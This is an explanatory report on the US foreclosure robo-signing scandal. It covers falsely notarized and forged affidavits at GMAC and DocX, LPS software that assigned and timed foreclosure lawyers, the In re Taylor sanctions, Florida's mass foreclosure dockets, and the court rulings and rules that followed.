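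Stephan described his routine openly when lawyers asked, but Brown tried to hide hers. DocX tested whether new employees could imitate signatures, and Brown admitted that she and others had lied to the parent company's auditors and to the FBI. The parent company closed DocX in early 2010. In November 2012, Brown pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and a federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*. A Michigan court also sentenced her to 40 months to 20 years for racketeering. The Michigan inquiry began after county officials reported suspected forgeries, according to Legal Newsline's *Mich. AG announces sentencing in DocX president case*.

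"Robo-signing" came to describe both companies' practices, but it covers three separate wrongs: unchecked facts, false notarization and forgery. A signer who doesn't check the facts may still swear to something true, so the harm depends on how many errors a proper check would have caught. With false notarization, a court receives an unsworn statement presented as sworn testimony, even if every fact in it is right. With forgery, the person named as the signer never signed the document.

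Stephan's affidavits stated facts he hadn't checked and were falsely notarized, but the signatures were his own. GMAC could try to repair such an affidavit by having someone else check the file and swear to it properly. Replacing a forged assignment is harder because it requires a new signature from someone authorized to act for the company that held the mortgage, and that company may have closed.

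### How defense lawyers exposed the practice

GMAC had received a clear warning four years before Cox questioned Stephan. In January 2006 James Kowalski, a lawyer defending Robert and Lillian Jackson in a Florida foreclosure, questioned GMAC signing officer Margie Kwiatanowski. She had sworn that she had reviewed the Jacksons' loan file, but she had taken the date of default from a summary screen, which would not have shown whether the borrowers disputed it. Another department was supposed to put disputed loans on hold before they reached her.

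Kowalski told her that the Jacksons had canceled checks showing that GMAC had cashed two payments around the time of the supposed default. She replied that the payment research department would handle that. She also admitted that she put signed affidavits in a folder for a notary to complete later.

The judge found that GMAC had submitted "false testimony" and threw out the affidavits, but allowed the foreclosure case to continue. He ordered the loan's owner to pay for the Jacksons' legal work on the deposition. He also told GMAC to confirm in writing that it had changed its procedures for that owner's Florida loans.

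GMAC's legal staff sent the court a policy directive in June 2006. It required signers to read every document, to sign only in front of the notary, and not to verify court papers "unless you have independently reviewed and checked the facts". Following these rules would have prevented nearly everything Stephan later described. A GMAC lawyer certified the directive as "a reaffirmation of existing procedures", but Cox says the company never followed it. By 2008, according to Cox, Kwiatanowski was Stephan's supervisor.

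Another lawyer questioned Stephan in Florida in December 2009, and he gave much the same answers he later gave Cox. Seven weeks after the Florida questioning, the Maine judge accepted his affidavit against Bradbury.

The warnings had little effect partly because few borrowers had lawyers. Cox estimated that fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it, and that servicers lost more than 75% of their summary judgment motions against the volunteer and legal-aid lawyers he worked with. If both estimates are right, a servicer would lose such a motion in only about one case in twenty. These are an advocate's estimates, but GMAC itself told the New Jersey Supreme Court that borrowers had contested only about 4% of its more than 4,000 foreclosures there, according to a 2011 ProPublica investigation.

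Challenging an affidavit was also expensive. The Maine court later valued the legal work on Stephan's deposition and the motion for sanctions at $23,779.36, almost a third of the principal that Bradbury owed. Few borrowers in default could have paid that. Even a successful challenge might affect only that case. In August 2010 GMAC told a federal court in Maine that the Florida order applied only to Florida loans, and that its relevance elsewhere was "significantly overstated".

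Cox sent copies of the transcript to lawyers defending homeowners in other states, and excerpts appeared on a Florida lawyer's blog. Lawyers challenging Stephan's other affidavits now had evidence against them without having to travel to Pennsylvania to question him. GMAC accused Cox of "malicious dissemination" and asked the court to stop him from sharing the transcript or using it in his other cases against the company.

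Judge Keith Powers refused in September 2010. He held that corporate embarrassment was not reason enough, and noted that Stephan's similar testimony from Florida was already online. He also ruled that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, citing GMAC's failure to stop after the 2006 order. He ordered Fannie Mae to pay for the work of exposing it. Maine's highest court upheld his decision the next year, calling the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice", but did not require him to hold anyone in contempt.

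GMAC had halted evictions in 23 states a week before Powers ruled in Maine. Other banks soon suspended foreclosures too, and the attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation.

### Errors of form or substance?

Servicers generally admitted the bad paperwork but denied that it had led to wrong results. GMAC made this defense in the federal case in Maine. The borrower, Gordon James, had admitted missing payments, and a second GMAC employee had since sworn to the main facts. The company's lawyers wrote, "Rushed and abbreviated procedures, however improper, are not the same as 'bad faith'". They argued that ruling for James because of a faulty affidavit would give him a windfall.

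They had a point about the remedy, since James had still missed payments even though Stephan had signed the affidavit improperly. But GMAC acknowledged that the affidavit was also wrong to say that Stephan's own endorsement had transferred the note to its current owner. GMAC's lawyers had asked him to add that endorsement because they thought the original note lacked one. GMAC later found the original, which already had the necessary endorsement. The company called the mistake inadvertent and immaterial, since the owner was the same either way.

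Executives defended the foreclosures themselves. Thomas Marano, who ran the mortgage business of GMAC's parent company, told Congress that its review had found no foreclosure on a borrower who was not in default. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house." The affidavits do not show whether these claims were true, because the people who signed them had not checked the facts. Testing the claims required going back through the loan files.

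GMAC also continued to foreclose using assignments that Stephan had signed. A spokeswoman, Gina Proia, told ProPublica that the signer of an assignment needs authority but need not know any particular facts. This distinction is reasonable because an assignment is not testimony.

But Stephan sometimes lacked the authority to sign, too. GMAC wanted to foreclose on a New York homeowner whose original lender, Ameriquest, had gone out of business in 2007 without leaving the necessary assignment. "The problem is we do not have signing authority", Stephan wrote to a colleague and the law firm. On July 7, 2010, a month after his deposition in the Bradbury case, he signed the assignment anyway, as an officer of Ameriquest. GMAC later acknowledged that he had no authority to do so, and said it would seek that authority and proceed with the foreclosure.

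In 2011 GMAC had two document execution teams of 13 people each, and it said it had improved its training and procedures. Cox objected that employees were still checking the figures against the company's database instead of the original documents. Proia replied that checking the database was sufficient.

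## The software that assigned and timed foreclosure lawyers

The law firms that drafted Stephan's affidavits sent them to GMAC through a computer system run by Lender Processing Services (LPS), DocX's parent company. LPS software also distributed foreclosure cases among lawyers and timed their work. By late 2010 the company handled more than half of the country's foreclosures and had 14 of the 15 largest servicers as customers, according to Paltrow's December 2010 Reuters investigation, *Legal woes mount for a foreclosure kingpin*.

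Many servicers kept their loan accounts on an LPS program called the Mortgage Servicing Package. In October 2010, LPS said the program covered about half of all U.S. mortgages by dollar volume. A separate program, LPS Desktop, managed loans in default.

### From default to law firm

Christian Hymer, an LPS vice president, testified about Desktop in January 2010, in a lawsuit that Kristin Bain had brought in Seattle against LPS, MERS and several other companies. *Deposition of Christian S. Hymer* (Paradigm Reporting & Captioning, 2010) records his testimony that a foreclosure began when a servicer flagged a loan in its own records. Desktop picked up the flag in a data file, along with images of the note, the mortgage and other papers. He said LPS had no part in the decision to foreclose.

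Under contracts that Paltrow obtained, LPS had direct access to servicers' computers, detected defaults itself and started foreclosures using criteria the banks had set. A bank that relied on such criteria decided once which kinds of loans to foreclose on, and nobody there had to look at a household's case before it went to a lawyer.

Some servicers named a law firm for each loan. Others gave LPS a list of firms and a set of rules, and a program called New Refs applied the rules. A rule might divide loans among firms by the last digit of the loan number, or send every Fannie Mae loan in a state to the same firm. None of the rules Hymer gave as examples depended on a firm's speed or accuracy.

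The offer then appeared on the firm's Desktop screen. Paltrow reports that the firm had at most a couple of hours to accept it. An unnamed LPS insider described a stricter standard, "3/3/30", to the finance blog Naked Capitalism (*Fannie Increases Restrictions on Lender Processing Services, Other Technology Middlemen*, 2010). It gave a firm three minutes to respond, three days to file its first motion and 30 days to resolve the case. Thirty days can't have been realistic everywhere, since Hymer testified that a typical foreclosure might take 35 days in one state and 365 in another.

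A law firm that accepted a referral paid LPS up front. Hymer put the technology fee at $5 to $75 per referral and the administrative support charge at another $75 to $100 for a typical foreclosure. Because the fee was flat, he argued, LPS gained nothing from a foreclosure sale and preferred that the borrower and servicer reach a deal, which left it with less to manage. By the same reasoning, LPS spent less on a quick foreclosure than on a slow one.

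### Green, yellow and red

Desktop tracked each stage of a case, such as the filing of the complaint. Hymer testified that LPS set no deadlines. The servicers determined the due dates in Desktop's templates. A firm that could not meet one had to explain why and request an extension, which LPS could approve or refuse. If a firm took longer than the state average, LPS would ask whether it needed help.

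Some of this speed helped borrowers. When a borrower phoned to ask what it would cost to catch up on a loan, the servicer needed to know the lawyers' fees before it could answer. Hymer said the time to get that figure had fallen from four hours to under 15 minutes.

LPS also color-coded firms by speed, with green for the fastest, yellow for slower ones and red for the slowest. "We don't rank them," Hymer said, although he acknowledged that LPS used colors to group firms as above average, average or below average. Company newsletters that Paltrow obtained show that LPS gave yearly awards to the consistently fastest firms. In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, *In re Jonathan R. Thorne and Darlene S. Thorne* (2011), a couple alleged that LPS also paid firms bonuses for fast work. LPS won that case because it had played no part in the couple's bankruptcy,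 so the court never tested the allegation.

Paltrow found that firms with a red rating stopped getting work, and that slow firms often took longer because their lawyers prepared and reviewed documents carefully. Green ratings went to firms that accepted offers and filed almost instantly, often using clerical staff with little supervision from lawyers.

LPS denied using the ratings to punish anyone. A spokeswoman, Michelle Kersch, said the ratings let firms compare their speed with the average for a wide group. In a statement reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Lender Processing Services Makes False Statements About Pending Litigation in SEC Filing* (2010), the company also said that servicers chose the lawyers and set the timelines.

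Paltrow cites deposition testimony and other sources for his finding, but does not say how many firms lost work or how much. His finding and LPS's denial could both be true. According to Hymer, servicers also received the timing reports, so a servicer could have dropped a slow firm from its list without any decision by LPS.

### Why timing favors careless firms

Such a system could encourage carelessness without anyone ordering it, because the ratings measured how long a task took rather than whether the facts in the filing were right. Few borrowers contested their cases, so errors seldom came to light. A firm that read every file would therefore look slower than a firm that read none, and might look no more accurate.

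Suppose two firms each receive 100 cases a month, and only one checks its files. If the servicer moves 10% of the careful firm's remaining caseload to its faster rival every month, after a year the careful firm will receive 28 cases a month and its rival 172. The share of cases that get a proper check will have fallen from half to 14%, although neither firm has changed how it works.

Comparing firms with their average adds to the pressure. If three firms take two, four and nine days to file, the average is five days, and the four-day firm is faster than average. Once the nine-day firm's cases are taken away, the average drops to three days and the four-day firm is slower than average. Hymer said that LPS's scorecard changed with the legal environment and measured "what's possible at this point in time".

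Some slow firms were probably just inefficient, and a firm with enough lawyers could be both fast and accurate. But servicers set the lawyers' fees in advance, so a firm that hired more lawyers to check its files would probably have made less profit.

### The Taylors' missing payments

The bankruptcy of Niles and Angela Taylor, a Pennsylvania couple, is the best-documented example of lawyers relying on LPS software. The case reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In *In re Taylor*, Judge Fuentes (2011) blamed "overreliance on computerized processes in a high-volume practice" and the failure of lawyers and their clients to take responsibility for knowing the facts.

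The Taylors filed for bankruptcy in September 2007 under Chapter 13, which lets people keep their home while they catch up on missed mortgage payments, provided they also make the current ones. The filing triggered an automatic stay, which stopped any foreclosure.

HSBC, the bank that held the Taylors' mortgage, believed their house was in a flood zone, so it bought flood insurance for the house and billed them about $180 a month. The Taylors disputed the charge and kept making their regular mortgage payments without it. HSBC treated each payment as partial, so its records showed them falling further behind every month. The Taylors eventually won the insurance dispute.

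In October 2007 the law firm Moss Codilis filed HSBC's claim, using information from the bank's database. Nobody at HSBC reviewed it. The claim gave the wrong monthly payment, had the wrong mortgage note attached and undervalued the house by about $100,000. The Moss Codilis lawyer responsible later testified that he reviewed only a 10% sample of the claims that carried his electronic signature, according to Sather (2009), a blog account of the bankruptcy court's opinion. The claim against the Taylors was not in the sample.

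In January 2008 HSBC hired a different firm, the Udren Law Firm, to ask the court to lift the stay so that it could foreclose. HSBC hired Udren through NewTrak, an LPS system that passed instructions and data from lenders to lawyers. NewTrak supplied the loan number, the Taylors' name and address, the payment amounts, the late fees and the amount past due. It did not include the correspondence about flood insurance, and apparently had no information about the Taylors' equity, the value of the house beyond what they owed on it.

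Employees who were not lawyers wrote the motion from this data. The motion stated that the Taylors had missed monthly payments of $1,455 from November 1 to January 15, and put the total at $4,367. It also subtracted a "suspense balance" of $1,040 without explaining it, and stated that the Taylors had little or no equity in the house.

Lorraine Doyle, a managing attorney with 27 years of experience, filed the motion after comparing it with printouts of NewTrak screens. "In effect, she simply proofread the document," Fuentes wrote. Doyle admitted that the statement about equity was part of the standard form, and the printouts could not have confirmed it. She knew nothing about the value of the house and had not asked about it.

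The bankruptcy court found that the real dispute was over $540 at most, or three months of flood insurance. The motion, which cost the Taylors $800, had presented a debt about eight times as large.

### Warnings that the firm ignored

The Taylors' lawyer answered in February 2008 with copies of six checks, four of which HSBC had cashed. In March she objected to HSBC's original claim, pointing out the wrong monthly payment and the insurance dispute. Doyle replied that all the figures in the claim were accurate, although her own motion had given a different monthly payment.

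Along with its motion, the Udren firm had also sent the Taylors formal requests to admit that they had made no payments and had no equity. Under the court rules, failing to answer such a request within 30 days counts as admitting it, and the Taylors' lawyer had not answered. At a hearing in May, a junior associate named Fitzgibbon asked the judge to rule for HSBC based on these admissions, even though he had evidence that HSBC had received payments.

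The judge, Diane Weiss Sigmund, refused and told the firm to get a full payment history from HSBC. Fitzgibbon returned in June without one. He said he had repeatedly asked for it through NewTrak and could not contact HSBC directly.

That answer prompted Sigmund (2009), in *In re Taylor*, to begin an inquiry that took four lengthy hearings. HSBC's new lawyers settled the dispute over the claim in an hour by meeting the other side with all the relevant information at hand.

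### Why the firm did not call its client

Fitzgibbon was wrong about the contract. According to Sather, the firm's agreement with LPS stated that the firm would "never be prohibited from directly contacting any client" when it thought contact necessary. Hymer also testified that LPS had reminded law firms of this right.

In practice, Hymer acknowledged, lawyers typically went to LPS before contacting a servicer, and Fuentes found it clear that someone in the chain had discouraged direct contact with HSBC. The bank's instructions gave the Udren firm three choices: postpone the hearing, settle on fixed terms that gave the Taylors up to six months to catch up, or go ahead with the motion. None of these required talking to HSBC, and nobody at the bank expected the firm to do so.

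The firm employed ten lawyers and 130 paralegals and processors. Doyle left the court appearances to Fitzgibbon, who had been a lawyer for only a month when the case began. Nobody at the firm seems to have understood how NewTrak worked. Sigmund concluded that the procedures for taking a problem to the client "existed on paper only". She ordered HSBC to tell its law firms that they could contact it directly and that doing so would not count against them.

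### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

Bankruptcy Rule 9011 requires lawyers to make an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before they present facts to a court. They must have evidence for those facts or say that they only expect to find it. A lawyer can break the rule without acting in bad faith. Doyle's side argued that the statements about missed payments were literally true, since the Taylors had not paid the full amount HSBC demanded. Fuentes answered that a literally true statement can still break the rule if it misleads the court. Anyone reading the motion would have thought that the Taylors had simply stopped paying.

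The harder question was how far a lawyer may trust a client's computer records. Fuentes accepted that lawyers can usually rely on plausible records, and that they could hardly function if they had to investigate every fact independently. But a lawyer must work out which facts matter and ask the client for them. She may not "simply settle for the information her client determines in advance", especially when an automated system provides it.

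This is a modest requirement. Doyle had to ask HSBC whether it had any information about why the Taylors were behind, and to respond when the other side produced checks. She didn't have to audit the bank's accounts. Fuentes presumed that if she had asked, HSBC would have sent her the file on the flood insurance. He thought she had "essentially abdicated her professional judgment to a black box".

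Fuentes was also concerned that everyone involved could blame someone else. HSBC had handed the work to LPS, LPS regarded itself as a conduit for information, and the lawyers relied on the data they received. He held the lawyers responsible because they had vouched for the facts to the court. He wrote that Rule 11, the equivalent in ordinary civil cases, "requires more than a rubber-stamping of the results of an automated process".

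Sigmund had thought it reasonable for lenders to use technology and cheaper labor when a borrower had no defense, but wrote that once a borrower objected, a lawyer must "cease processing files and act like a lawyer". Fuentes placed the duty earlier, because he thought no reasonable lawyer would have filed the motion without asking the client about the missed payments. His standard gives more protection to borrowers who never respond.

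The case is weaker evidence about the speed ratings. Fuentes found no extraordinary deadline pressure in the Taylors' case and did not mention the colors in his opinion, but he agreed that the Udren firm's emphasis on high-volume, high-speed work had led to the violations.

### Three courts and a mild punishment

Sigmund issued sanctions in April 2009 but imposed no fines. Doyle had to take three credits of ethics classes. Mark Udren, the firm's owner, had to learn to use NewTrak and spend a day watching his staff use it, and he and Doyle had to hold a training session. Fitzgibbon had broken the rule too, but Sigmund spared him because he was inexperienced. She did not sanction LPS either, finding that it had not dictated how the firm handled problem cases.

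A federal district judge, John Fullam, overturned the sanctions in February 2010. He held that the Taylors' lawyer was at least equally to blame for the confusion, since she had ignored the requests for admission and made false statements of her own. He also thought Sigmund had punished the firm to "send a message" about problems throughout the bankruptcy courts. Fullam suggested clearer rules instead, noting that New Jersey's bankruptcy court required the client to certify the facts.

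This argument has some merit, because a rule for every case would do more than ethics classes for one lawyer. But Sather (2010) pointed out in *District Court Reverses Sanctions Ruling in Legal Technology Case* that the other lawyer's mistakes had no bearing on what Doyle checked before she filed. The Third Circuit agreed that those mistakes had not caused the false statements, and noted that many people in bankruptcy have no lawyer. In August 2011 it restored the sanctions against Doyle and the firm, but not those against Udren, because his only role in the case was owning the firm. The sanctions against HSBC also stood, because the bank had never appealed.

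### The orders against LPS

LPS stopped signing documents for servicers around February 2010 but helped some of them set up their own signing operations. It sent notaries to one client, American Home Mortgage Servicing. Two of the notaries told Paltrow that about six employees together signed some 200 affidavits in roughly an hour each morning without reading them. The client said independent audits had found no robo-signing.

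Four federal banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, took action against LPS in April 2011. Their *Consent Order* alleged that LPS employees had sworn to debts without knowledge or review, and that the company had failed to add enough staff and money as foreclosures rose. LPS agreed to the order without admitting or denying the allegations. The order required it to plan its staffing around expected volumes and find a way to measure whether it had enough people. LPS also had to pay for an independent review of the documents it had signed from 2008 to 2010 and of whether they had cost borrowers money.

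In January 2013, LPS agreed to pay $120.6 million to 46 states and the District of Columbia (Oregon Department of Justice, 2013). The payment equaled less than two months of revenue for the company's default business, which had brought in more than $816 million in 2011.

The settlement banned LPS from encouraging lawyers' speed or volume "to the detriment of accuracy". This wording doesn't forbid timing or comparing law firms. To enforce the ban, a state would presumably have to check filings against the loan records to show that accuracy had suffered.

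The settlement also required LPS to ensure that foreclosure and bankruptcy lawyers could communicate directly with the servicer, a right the Udren firm already had under its contract.

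## How courts, legislatures and regulators responded

Foreclosure cases were overwhelming some courts well before "robo-signing" became a familiar word. Florida, where every foreclosure is a lawsuit, had half of the pending foreclosure suits in the 23 states that foreclose through the courts, according to *Florida* (Coffey, 2012). In December 2009, the state's Supreme Court expected to end the year with about 456,000 pending foreclosure suits. One law firm, run by David J. Stern, filed 70,382 foreclosure cases in 2009, or about 280 every working day, according to *Florida's High-Speed Answer to a Foreclosure Mess* (Morgenson and Fabrikant, 2010).

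### Florida's foreclosure courts

In 2010 Florida's legislature approved $9.6 million for a one-year effort to reduce the foreclosure backlog, $6 million for the courts and $3.6 million for the clerks. The courts hired retired judges, magistrates and case managers. The money came from the courts' and clerks' own trust funds, including one funded by foreclosure filing fees, according to Wilhelm's *New Fourth Circuit Foreclosure Court to start July 1* (2010).

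*Chief judges use one-time allocations to move foreclosure cases* (The Florida Bar News, 2010) reports that the courts aimed to clear 62% of the backlog, or 347,165 cases, by the end of June 2011. Judge John Laurent, who chaired the trial courts' budget commission, explained that the legislature had funded 62% of the courts' request, so they could potentially process 62% of the cases. The percentage was not based on an estimate of how long a foreclosure case takes. The courts received $6 million, or about $17 per targeted case.

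Lee County, in southwest Florida, started a "mass foreclosure docket" in December 2008. A Wall Street Journal reporter who visited in early 2009 found judges hearing about a thousand cases a day. One homeowner brought her mortgage bills and letters from her lender, and her hearing lasted less than 20 seconds, according to the article as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ Is Incredible on Foreclosure Court* (2009).

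The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the fullest account of this docket in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari or Writ of Prohibition* (2011). It filed the petition for Georgi Merrigan, a paramedic who had fallen behind on her mortgage after leaving work to care for her badly injured husband. The petition is one side's argument, but it quotes the court's own emails and statistics. Each month the court aimed to dispose of 1,040 more foreclosure cases than lenders had filed. In August 2010 Judge John Carlin approved 175 hearing slots a day for each retired judge. The year before, he had proposed 200 and discussed 400.

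Holding 175 hearings in an eight-hour day leaves about two minutes and 45 seconds for each. Holding 400 would leave 72 seconds, the same average time Jeffrey Stephan had for each of his 400 daily documents at GMAC. Some of these cases needed little time because nobody came to oppose them, but in those cases the judge was the last person who might notice a bad affidavit.

From July to September 2010, the circuit that includes Lee County disposed of 9,613 foreclosure cases. It decided 82% of them by summary judgment and held no trials.

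### Rules that Lee County stopped enforcing

Florida's rules required a party seeking summary judgment to serve its evidence at least 20 days before the hearing, so that the other side could examine it. The ACLU submitted its petition with an analysis of Lee County's dockets for the two years to January 2011. The analysis found more than 6,950 foreclosure judgments in which the lender had filed an essential document, such as the note, less than 20 days before the judgment. In more than 5,290 of these, some of the evidence arrived the same day.

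One judge wrote to a colleague that he told lawyers it was "wiser" to file the original note and mortgage on the day of the hearing, and that objections were "few and far between". The email was about keeping track of original documents, so he may only have wanted to stop the court from losing them, but filing them that day left the borrower no time to check them.

Another rule required lenders to attach sworn or certified copies of the papers their affidavits mentioned. On December 2, 2010, a judge signed an order stating that "Lee County is not requiring" plaintiffs to comply with it. Four weeks later, the court issued a correction saying that the rule applied to everyone. According to a defense lawyer's affidavit, the judge who signed the correction later said in court that he would keep denying motions based on the rule.

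The schedule also favored the side that wanted a quick judgment. Each case went to a "docket sounding", a short hearing at which a judge could grant summary judgment, postpone the case or set it for trial, but would hear no other motions. A borrower who wanted the lender to hand over documents had to get a separate hearing first, and often no date was available in time. The docket analysis found 253 judgments against borrowers whose requests to compel the lender to produce evidence were still undecided. Judges let another lawyer in the room stand in for a lender's lawyer who failed to appear, but they could grant the lender's motion if the borrower was absent.

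A case in Clay County, near Jacksonville, shows what a hurried court could miss. AmTrust, a failed Ohio bank whose business now belonged to another bank, sought to foreclose on Rodney Waters, who was two years behind on his payments. His lawyer produced documents indicating that Fannie Mae owned the note, but in August 2010 a retired judge ruled for AmTrust. A month later Morgenson and Fabrikant asked Fannie Mae, which confirmed that it was the owner, and AmTrust's lawyer admitted this to the court the next day. Waters still owed the money, but his lawyer had hoped to negotiate a smaller loan with the note's owner, and the judge had awarded the house to AmTrust instead.

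### How the courts defended the dockets

Keith Cary, the chief judge of Lee County's circuit, asked the appeals court to reject Merrigan's petition. He argued that when a borrower admits defaulting, there is often nothing left for a trial to decide, and that other lawyers' complaints were hearsay with no bearing on Merrigan's case. In its reply, quoted in HousingWire's *ACLU counters Florida court, calls 'rocket docket' unconstitutional*, the ACLU said it did not object to a special foreclosure division that followed the ordinary rules, but that Cary had never claimed this one did. According to the ACLU, the appeals court denied the petition in June 2011 in a one-line order, without addressing either side's arguments.

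Other chief judges pointed out that delay also harmed people. J. Thomas McGrady, of a Gulf coast circuit, said that foreclosures were crowding out people with other kinds of lawsuits, who were also entitled to their day in court. Victor Tobin, in Broward County, said that borrowers who came to court "get fully, fully heard". "We are a court system, not a CPA firm," A.C. Soud, the retired judge who ran the program around Jacksonville, told the Florida Bar News.

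The state's chief justice, Canady (2010), wrote to all the chief judges in November that the 62% goal should not interfere with deciding each case on its merits. He attached a memo in which Laurent insisted that the goal "is not a quota". Press and civil-liberties groups had also complained that some courts were keeping the public out of foreclosure hearings, often because judges held them in their chambers, and Canady ordered the chief judges to make sure that hearings were open. But Lee County had set its own monthly target, and Canady's memo did not limit how many cases a judge could hear in a day.

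The program cleared 201,524 cases, about 58% of the goal. More than half were dismissals, most of them probably requested by banks that had filed faulty paperwork, according to The Real Deal's *Florida courts clear 200,000 foreclosure cases, mostly dismissals* (2011). The banks probably meant to refile some of these cases later.

The legislature did not renew the funding for retired judges, and hearings remained short. One day that October, a judge in the Orlando area handled about 125 foreclosure cases an hour, or 29 seconds each, his assistant told the Orlando Sentinel. Many were dismissed or postponed. The judge said he was disappointed to lose the retired judges' help. The state later paid for retired judges again. Vermont Public's *Foreclosure Process Hammers Florida's Housing Market* (2013) describes a trial in Tampa that took about three minutes, at a time when a Florida foreclosure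 took nearly two and a half years, almost all of it spent waiting.

### Judges who insisted on proof

Florida's appeals courts were stricter. Coffey found that they did not grant borrowers relief out of sympathy, and one reversed a trial judge who had postponed a sale for five weeks because "people are having a hard time now". But they refused to relax the procedures lenders had to follow. In *BAC Funding Consortium v. Jean-Jacques* (2010), an appeals court held that a bank had to prove it validly held the note and mortgage before it could foreclose. These rulings could help only borrowers who appealed, and few borrowers contested their cases even in the trial court.

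The best-known refusal came from Massachusetts, where lenders can foreclose without going to court. *An Evolving Foreclosure Landscape* (Pitegoff and Underkuffler, 2011) traces the two cases the state's highest court decided together as *U.S. Bank v. Ibanez* in 2011. Antonio Ibanez had borrowed $103,500 to buy a house in Springfield. The original lender signed an assignment of his mortgage but left the recipient's name blank, and someone later stamped in "Option One Mortgage Corporation". Option One then signed another blank assignment. U.S. Bank, as trustee of a trust holding about 1,220 loans, said the mortgage had passed through three more companies into that trust.

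U.S. Bank foreclosed in July 2007 and bought the house itself, but did not receive a written assignment of the mortgage until more than a year after the sale. In the other case, Wells Fargo foreclosed on Mark and Tammy LaRace the same day and received its assignment ten months later. Both banks then asked the Massachusetts Land Court to confirm that they owned the houses.

Neither Ibanez nor the LaRaces responded at first, and the banks asked for default judgments. The judge could have granted them, but he instead asked whether banks that did not yet hold the mortgages had been entitled to foreclose. The banks answered that assigning mortgages after the foreclosure sale was customary in the industry.

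The high court ruled against the banks. It reasoned that because Massachusetts lets a mortgage holder sell a house without a judge's approval, the holder must strictly follow the terms of that power, including who may use it. A foreclosure by anyone else is void. The banks also argued that the securitization contracts had transferred the mortgages before the sales, but they could not prove it. U.S. Bank produced a 273-page offering document for investors, but not a schedule listing Ibanez's loan. Wells Fargo produced a schedule, but it had no names, addresses or loan numbers that matched the LaRaces.

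Two justices wrote separately about the banks' "utter carelessness" with their paperwork. They acknowledged that the borrowers had defaulted and had suffered no apparent unfairness, but said that this was not the point. The ruling left the debts in place but denied the banks clean title from sales they had not proved they had the right to hold.

In *Bank of New York v. Raftogianis* (2010), a New Jersey court dismissed a foreclosure case because the bank could not show that it had the note when it filed suit. The bank was free to file again, and some lawyers saw such rulings as expensive technicalities because a bank could usually fix its papers and start over. But the court explained that the filing date affects what the borrower owes. Before the lender files, a New Jersey homeowner can catch up on missed payments without also paying the lender's legal fees, so a lender that sues before it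 has the right to do so can make it more expensive for the borrower to keep the house.

### Putting a lawyer's name behind the filing

Judges can reject bad documents case by case, but rules can also apply to cases in which nobody objects. In February 2010, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring lenders to verify residential foreclosure complaints by having someone swear to the facts at the start of the case. While the court was considering rule changes, the Florida Bankers Association told it that lenders often destroyed paper records of ownership after scanning them, to prevent confusion (Lapidus, 2012, *What Really Happened*).

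Verification required someone to sign the complaint, but a servicer could produce that signature the same way it produced affidavits. New York's rule was harder to satisfy in bulk. From October 20, 2010, the lender's lawyer had to file an affirmation that the lawyer had taken reasonable steps to verify the papers, including contacting the lender's representatives to confirm that they had reviewed the crucial documents. If new facts emerged, the lawyer had to amend the affirmation. In 2011, the Third Circuit faulted the lawyer Lorraine Doyle in *In re Taylor* for failing to ask her client a similar question.

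New filings fell from an average of 3,500 a month to 775, according to the court system's *2011 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2011). In Westchester County they fell from about 200 to 30. The rule was not the only possible cause, because several large servicers had halted foreclosures that same month. Filings also dropped well below expectations in Florida. But Bank of America announced on October 18 that it would resume foreclosing in states where foreclosures go through the courts, and New York's filings stayed low for two years. Lenders filed about 48,000 new cases there in 2009 and 16,565 in the first nine months of 2012. The court system concluded that banks were having trouble complying with the rule.

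Some of the missing cases had been started but then stalled. The lawyer did not have to file the affirmation until the lender asked the court to assign a judge, so lenders could serve a homeowner with a lawsuit and then do nothing. In Brooklyn and Queens alone, about 6,000 cases were in this "shadow inventory", according to the *2012 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2012). These homeowners could not get the settlement conference they were entitled to under state law, because the court scheduled it only after the lender's request.

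New York closed the gap in two steps. In June 2012 a Brooklyn court began calling these homeowners in without waiting for the lenders, and other courts followed. Then the legislature required the lender's lawyer to file a "certificate of merit" with the original complaint, from August 30, 2013. Filings had already recovered by then. The *2013 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2013) projected about 44,000 for the year and suggested that banks had become better at meeting the affirmation requirement. That is encouraging if banks had started checking their files, but they may only have become more practiced at signing, and the filing numbers don't show which happened.

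The settlement conferences may have changed more than the affirmation did. Before the state introduced them in 2008 and 2009, foreclosure was "essentially a 'paper process'", according to the *2010 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2010), and by some estimates nearly 90% of homeowners never took part. In the year after the affirmation rule, only 10% missed all their conferences. Homeowners who attended could tell the court if the figures were wrong. The conferences also took a lot of work. The courts held 89,093 in less than ten months of 2010, and a case typically needed four to eight appearances. Some courts reassigned judges and staff from divorce cases.

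### Volume, money and habit

Florida and New York had similar populations, but Florida had about 471,000 pending foreclosures in July 2010 and New York about 78,000 that October. Florida's courts would have needed several times as much money to give each borrower as many appearances as New York's did. The difference in caseloads therefore explains much of the difference in the length of hearings.

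It does not explain Lee County's decision to stop requiring certified copies. The lender makes the copies, so the rule adds little work for a court, but it delays cases when a lender fails to comply. A court with a monthly target has a reason to avoid that delay. New York's affirmation, by contrast, made the party that filed so many cases responsible for checking them.

Florida's courts also depended on revenue from filing fees. Canady told state officials that foreclosure and other real-property cases were supposed to provide $293.6 million, or 77%, of the courts' main trust fund, according to HousingWire. When filings fell, the fund ran short. A lender pays the fee whether it wins or loses, so the money gave judges no direct reason to rule for lenders. But a rule that cut filings by three-quarters, as New York's may have done, would have cost the Florida courts a lot of revenue. Nothing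 in the record shows that this potential loss influenced a particular decision.

There is better evidence that courts accommodated the firms that appeared every day. In one email Carlin asked for someone to call the "big foreclosure firms" and have them schedule at least 500 cases each Friday. Courts have to arrange their calendars with someone, and the firms had enough cases to fill a day. Still, the arrangement suited the firms, which handled many cases in one block of time, while a borrower might lose half a day's pay waiting for a hearing of a few minutes.

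However, the banks did not always want speed. Two of their local lawyers complained of "getting burned out" by Lee County's pace. A state court official said lenders were not using all the available hearing time, and in Miami-Dade County they were canceling 55% of foreclosure sales at the last minute. Court officials thought the lenders wanted to avoid paying homeowners' association dues on the houses.

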